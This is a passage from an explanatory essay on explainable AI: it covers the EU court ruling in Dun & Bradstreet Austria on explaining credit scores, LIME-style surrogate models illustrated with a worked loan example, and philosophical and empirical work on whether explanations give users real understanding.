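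In *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (2022), Sullivan later added that the harm that may follow from accepting a false conclusion matters too. The greater that risk, the stronger the evidence scientists need that the model matches the world, and the more they need to know about how it works. An astronomer might reasonably use an opaque network to decide which stars to examine for planets, since a mistake would waste a night at the telescope. A hospital that used an equally accurate and opaque network to choose patients for surgery would need both stronger evidence and more knowledge of how the network works. So Sullivan agrees with Räz and Beisbart that people sometimes have to understand the model itself, but her reason is partly the harm a mistake could do, and not only what counts as an explanation.

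## A refused phone contract and the credit score behind it

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman a contract that would have cost 10 euros a month. An automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that rates people's creditworthiness, had found her not creditworthy enough. Her case led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), where she appears as CK. She wanted to understand the decision itself so that she could dispute it, unlike the doctors and astronomers who use a network to study the world.

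The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them. The operator refused the contract, and Dun & Bradstreet only supplied the score. But the Court had ruled in 2023 that a score itself counts as an automated decision if another business "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox.

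Dun & Bradstreet told CK her score and said that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that nobody could understand from this how the score had been produced. The company, which had pleaded trade secrets, disclosed nothing more, and the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. The score CK was given indicated very good credit, but the assessment behind the refusal indicated that she could not be trusted to pay 10 euros a month. Anyone who reasoned correctly from the company's explanation would have expected the operator to accept her.

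### What the Court required

CK asked another court in Vienna to enforce the ruling, and that court appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert's list included the personal data behind each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert said the company also had to list scores it had computed by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information.

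The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice what the GDPR requires. In February 2025 the Court answered that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and clearly enough for her to understand which of her data the company had used. The Court reasoned that the purpose of this right is to let people contest an automated decision and give their own point of view, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons for the decision. A company still has this duty when its calculations are complicated.

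Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough to meet this standard. Jonas and Kording's complete record of a microprocessor had the same problem. But the Court objected only to complex formulas, and a formula with two terms may well be the best explanation available.

The Court also suggested that the Vienna court could accept a simpler explanation, in which the company tells CK how far different data would have changed the result. This would answer a what-if question, but companies are not obliged to use this method. If the Vienna court finds that the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one Dun & Bradstreet showed her, the company must also explain why.

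If the company thinks an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much CK may see. Austria could not keep its rule that trade secrets generally override the right of access. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, notes that the Court only interprets EU law in such cases and the national court has to settle the dispute.

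### A straight line in place of a curve

Companies often answer what-if questions about a complicated model with a surrogate explanation, a simpler model that they fit to the original's outputs. Suppose a lender calculates an applicant's score as income − debt²/10, with both amounts in thousands of euros, and approves anyone who scores above 30. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 15 scores 50 − 22.5 = 27.5, so the lender refuses her.

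Now suppose that nobody can read the formula. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes how a widely used method called LIME would proceed. It makes many slightly altered copies of her application, runs them through the original model, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving most weight to the copies closest to the original. Near a debt of 15, each extra unit of debt costs about 3 points, so the surrogate is

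score ≈ income + 22.5 − 3 × debt

| Debt, with an income of 50 | True score | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 24.4 | 24.5 |
| 15 | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| 14 | 30.4 | 30.5 |
| 10 | 40.0 | 42.5 |
| 5 | 47.5 | 57.5 |

According to the surrogate, the applicant needs a debt below 14.17. The true threshold is 14.14, so the advice is nearly right. But the surrogate overstates her score by a tenth of the square of the difference between her debt and 15, so it is accurate to within one point for debts between about 12 and 18 and 10 points too high at a debt of 5.

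A second applicant has an income of 30 and a debt of 5. She also scores 27.5, but near her current level of debt, each unit lowers her score by only 1 point. Her surrogate predicts that she will get the loan once her debt falls below 2.5. But even if she paid back everything, the lender would still refuse her, because her score would be exactly 30. The lender could have discovered this by testing the proposed change on the real model before recommending it. Both applicants might reasonably ask why a unit of debt lowers one score three times as much as the other. The reason, which neither surrogate shows, is that each additional unit of debt lowers the score by more than the last.

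### Rationalization or idealization

Boris Babic and others have called such explanations "fool's gold". They argue that the reasons drawn from a surrogate may not be the actual reasons for a decision, and that users get a false impression of understanding. Cynthia Rudin argues that a surrogate must be wrong somewhere, because if it always matched the original model, nobody would need the original.

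Fleisher calls this the rationalization objection and restates it as an argument. A surrogate doesn't compute the same function as the original model, and it sometimes gives different results. An explanation with both defects probably doesn't provide much understanding, so surrogates don't either. Fleisher accepts that surrogates, including the lender's, have both defects. But he denies that this prevents understanding, because the ideal gas law has the same defects and people use it to understand gases.

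He thinks a good surrogate helps in the same ways as a scientific idealization, by being simple and by leaving out whatever makes no difference or would hide the pattern a person is interested in. A loan applicant, for example, mostly wants to know about small changes she could make, and LIME concentrates on small changes.

The lender's score shows how this can go wrong. For someone with a debt of 1, an extra unit lowers the score by about 0.2 points, so a report of the most important factors might leave debt out. If she concluded from this that debt doesn't matter and borrowed 10 more, her score would fall by 12 points. Fleisher recognizes that a factor that matters little for small changes can matter for large ones, but the applicant has to know this too, so a surrogate, like the ideal gas law, should come with a statement of its limits.

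Fleisher also defends only the claim that surrogates can provide understanding in principle. He concedes that LIME and similar methods often disagree about which features mattered most in the same decision, and that people can manipulate some of them. In *How can we trust opaque systems?*, Schuster and Boge (2025) propose agreement between different methods as a test, but add that several methods may agree and all be wrong. For instance, two methods that fit straight lines would make much the same mistake about a debt of 5. Schuster and Boge therefore want each method to give consistent results by itself before its agreement with the others counts as evidence.

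When a decision harms someone, Fleisher sets a stricter condition. If a lender tells an applicant that it refused her because of her income, but the model relied on something else, the lender has not respected her right to an explanation. This condition is close to the Court's phrase "actually applied". So a surrogate may be wrong about how much a unit of debt lowers the score, but not about whether debt was the reason for the refusal.

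### Judging an explanation by its use

In *Axe the X in XAI* (explainable AI), Páez proposes that we stop calling surrogates explanations, because he thinks scientific explanations must be true and surrogates are not. He suggests aiming for "understandable AI" instead. On his pragmatic view, a person understands a system if she can successfully use what she has learned about it, for example to infer what would have happened with different data, to repair the system, or even to outwit it. How much she needs to be able to do depends on who she is and what she wants, but other people can test whether she can do it.

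Páez prefers surrogates that cover a whole model, such as a short decision tree. For the lender's score, one might be: "If the debt is below 10, approve incomes above 35. Otherwise approve incomes above 60." From this tree, the first applicant would correctly conclude that a debt below 10 is enough, although her debt needn't fall that low. The second would see that paying off her debt won't help, which her local surrogate got wrong. But near each applicant's case, the tree is much cruder than her straight-line surrogate. Someone with an income of 65 and a debt of 20 would expect approval from the tree, but the real score is 25.

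He is more critical of counterfactual explanations, and the Court's suggestion is effectively one. From "With a debt of 14 you would have been approved", the applicant learns how to change the result but not why it changes. Such explanations also usually assume that everything else stays the same. Suppose she sells her car to reduce her debt from 15 to 14, but then can't get to her second job, so her income falls from 50 to 47. Her score is then 27.4, slightly worse than before. To use the explanation safely, she has to know how the inputs depend on one another in her own life, which she may well know better than the lender does.

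The criticism is fair if the applicant wants to be approved next time. CK mainly wanted to contest a refusal, and for that even a change she could never make may be informative. The expert's list gave date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data to be disclosed. If CK learned that a man with otherwise identical data would have got a different result, she could tell a court, even though she couldn't change her score.

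### Why she was refused and whether she would have paid

A lender might explain CK's score accurately and still be wrong about her. Oh and Jin argue that accurate predictions and a faithful explanation don't show how the world works. Their example is a set of networks that Alex DeGrave and others trained to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on X-rays from the same sources as their training data. Heatmaps, which colour the parts of a picture that most affected the result, showed that the networks relied partly on the markers radiographers use to label left and right. This explanation was faithful, since swapping the markers between pictures changed the results far more than swapping random patches of the same size. But the markers predicted the disease only because the pictures of infected and healthy people came from different places. At new hospitals, the networks lost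 about half of their performance.

Likewise, a faithful explanation of CK's credit score might be that her address lowered it. That would not show that people at that address fail to pay their phone bills, still less that she would. Showing that requires evidence about people and their bills, which no explanation of the model contains. Oh and Jin's argument therefore concerns what anyone may conclude about the person being scored, and is no objection to surrogates as explanations of a decision. CK might accept the company's account of how it reached her score and still object that the score was a poor predictor of whether she would pay.

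### What people learn from explanations

If people show understanding by using it, researchers should test them on cases that the explanation didn't cover, but often don't. Páez cites a survey of 117 papers that evaluated counterfactual explanations, only 36 of which included any study of users. The tests he reports had discouraging results. In one, people found heatmaps of very limited help in predicting how a network would classify new images.

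Jasper van der Waa and others tested whether people could identify the factor that had decided a system's advice and, separately, whether they could predict its advice in a new situation. Counterfactual explanations improved neither ability compared with no explanation. Rule-based explanations helped people identify the decisive factor but not predict new advice. Stefan Buijsman concludes from an earlier experiment, in which rules also did better than counterfactuals, that a counterfactual helps only when it suggests a reasonable generalization. These results are a reason for caution about the Court's suggestion. A true counterfactual about a smaller debt may be all an applicant needs to repair her own case, but she probably can't use it to predict the result in another.

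Language models can write longer explanations in plain English, and *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (Ai, Langer and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people learn from them. The subject was how to find a faulty part in an electrical circuit with as few tests as possible. The best first test divides the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, splitting them four and four yields one bit of information, while separating one from the other seven yields only 0.54. A program had learned this strategy from examples, and language models turned the program into explanations. Experts checked the highest-rated ones for errors and chose which to use.

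The analysis covered 144 people. Forty learned from practice alone, 62 also read the language models' explanations, and 42 read short ones by experts. They then chose the first test in 15 new problems. Five were about circuits, and the rest were about blocked water pipes or finding a number in an ordered list, where the same strategy works. The three groups did not differ significantly on any kind of problem. The study could have missed a small benefit with groups of this size, but it found no sign of a large one.

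Among the 56 people who had done best on their first problem, those who read the experts' explanations did better on the circuits than the others, while the language models' explanations made no difference. This subgroup analysis was exploratory, so the result needs confirmation. Ai and colleagues suspect that the language models' texts were too long for such a simple rule.

Three language models had rated the explanations, including two that had written some of them, but their ratings were a poor guide. On two other tasks, the models preferred texts produced in this way to templates that experts had written for earlier experiments, even though the templates had taught people something. The models date from early 2025 or before. Newer ones may write better explanations, but a company would still have to test those explanations on people to find out.

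A person's feeling of understanding may be no better a guide, as Lawson's confident cyclists showed. In *See What I Mean?*, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025) showed 455 people sixteen pictures with heatmaps and asked whether the AI had classified each picture correctly. They were right 51.4 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, yet their confidence averaged 73 per cent. They seem to have accepted about 70 per cent of the correct classifications and 67 per cent of the wrong ones, so the heatmaps hardly helped them tell the two apart. Participants with impaired vision were less confident and found the task harder, but were not significantly less accurate.

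This looks like the false impression of understanding that Babic and others warned about. However, everyone in the study saw a heatmap, so the study cannot show that the heatmaps made people overconfident. Labarta and colleagues also did not test whether the gap between confidence and accuracy could be due to chance, though that would be surprising with so many people.

### The applicant, the auditor and the developer

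Schuster and Boge describe a trade-off between how easily people can understand an explanation of a model and how faithful it is to the model. The most faithful description of a model is the model itself, which is too complicated to grasp. The right compromise depends on the person's task. Someone looking for an error in a model needs a more faithful explanation than someone deciding whether to trust one result.

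| Person | A question she should be able to answer | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | What would have changed the decision, and do I have grounds to contest it? | The true reasons, with a few what-if answers that someone has checked on the real model |
| Auditor | Did the company treat everyone by the rule that it describes? | The model or its formula, and the scores of many people |
| Developer | If I change this part, which decisions will change? | An account of the parts and how they work together, tested by changing them |

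The expert's list in CK's case, which contained a year's worth of other people's scores, would have been more useful to an auditor than to an applicant. An auditor could have used it to notice that two people with the same data had received different results, or that a factor the company never mentioned had affected the result. CK would have had to learn a lot of mathematics to use it, and the people on it had a right to privacy.

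A surrogate can be most useful to a developer, even though developers also need the most detail. Fleisher reports a classifier that reliably distinguished photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. LIME showed that it was relying on the snow, because the wolves in its training pictures happened to stand in it. The developers could then tell that the classifier would fail on other pictures, but not which weights to change. Retraining it on pictures of wolves without snow might make that unnecessary.

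The applicant can't check what she learns against other cases, because she has seen only her own. She therefore depends on the auditor, somewhat as the child in the burned house depended on her father. Under the Court's solution to the trade-secret problem, an authority or a court can examine what the company won't show CK. If an auditor had compared the company's account of "equal weighting" with the assessment the operator received, the contradiction would have been obvious. CK could tell that something was wrong only because the operator had refused her despite a good score. An applicant with a bad score and an equally false explanation would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.
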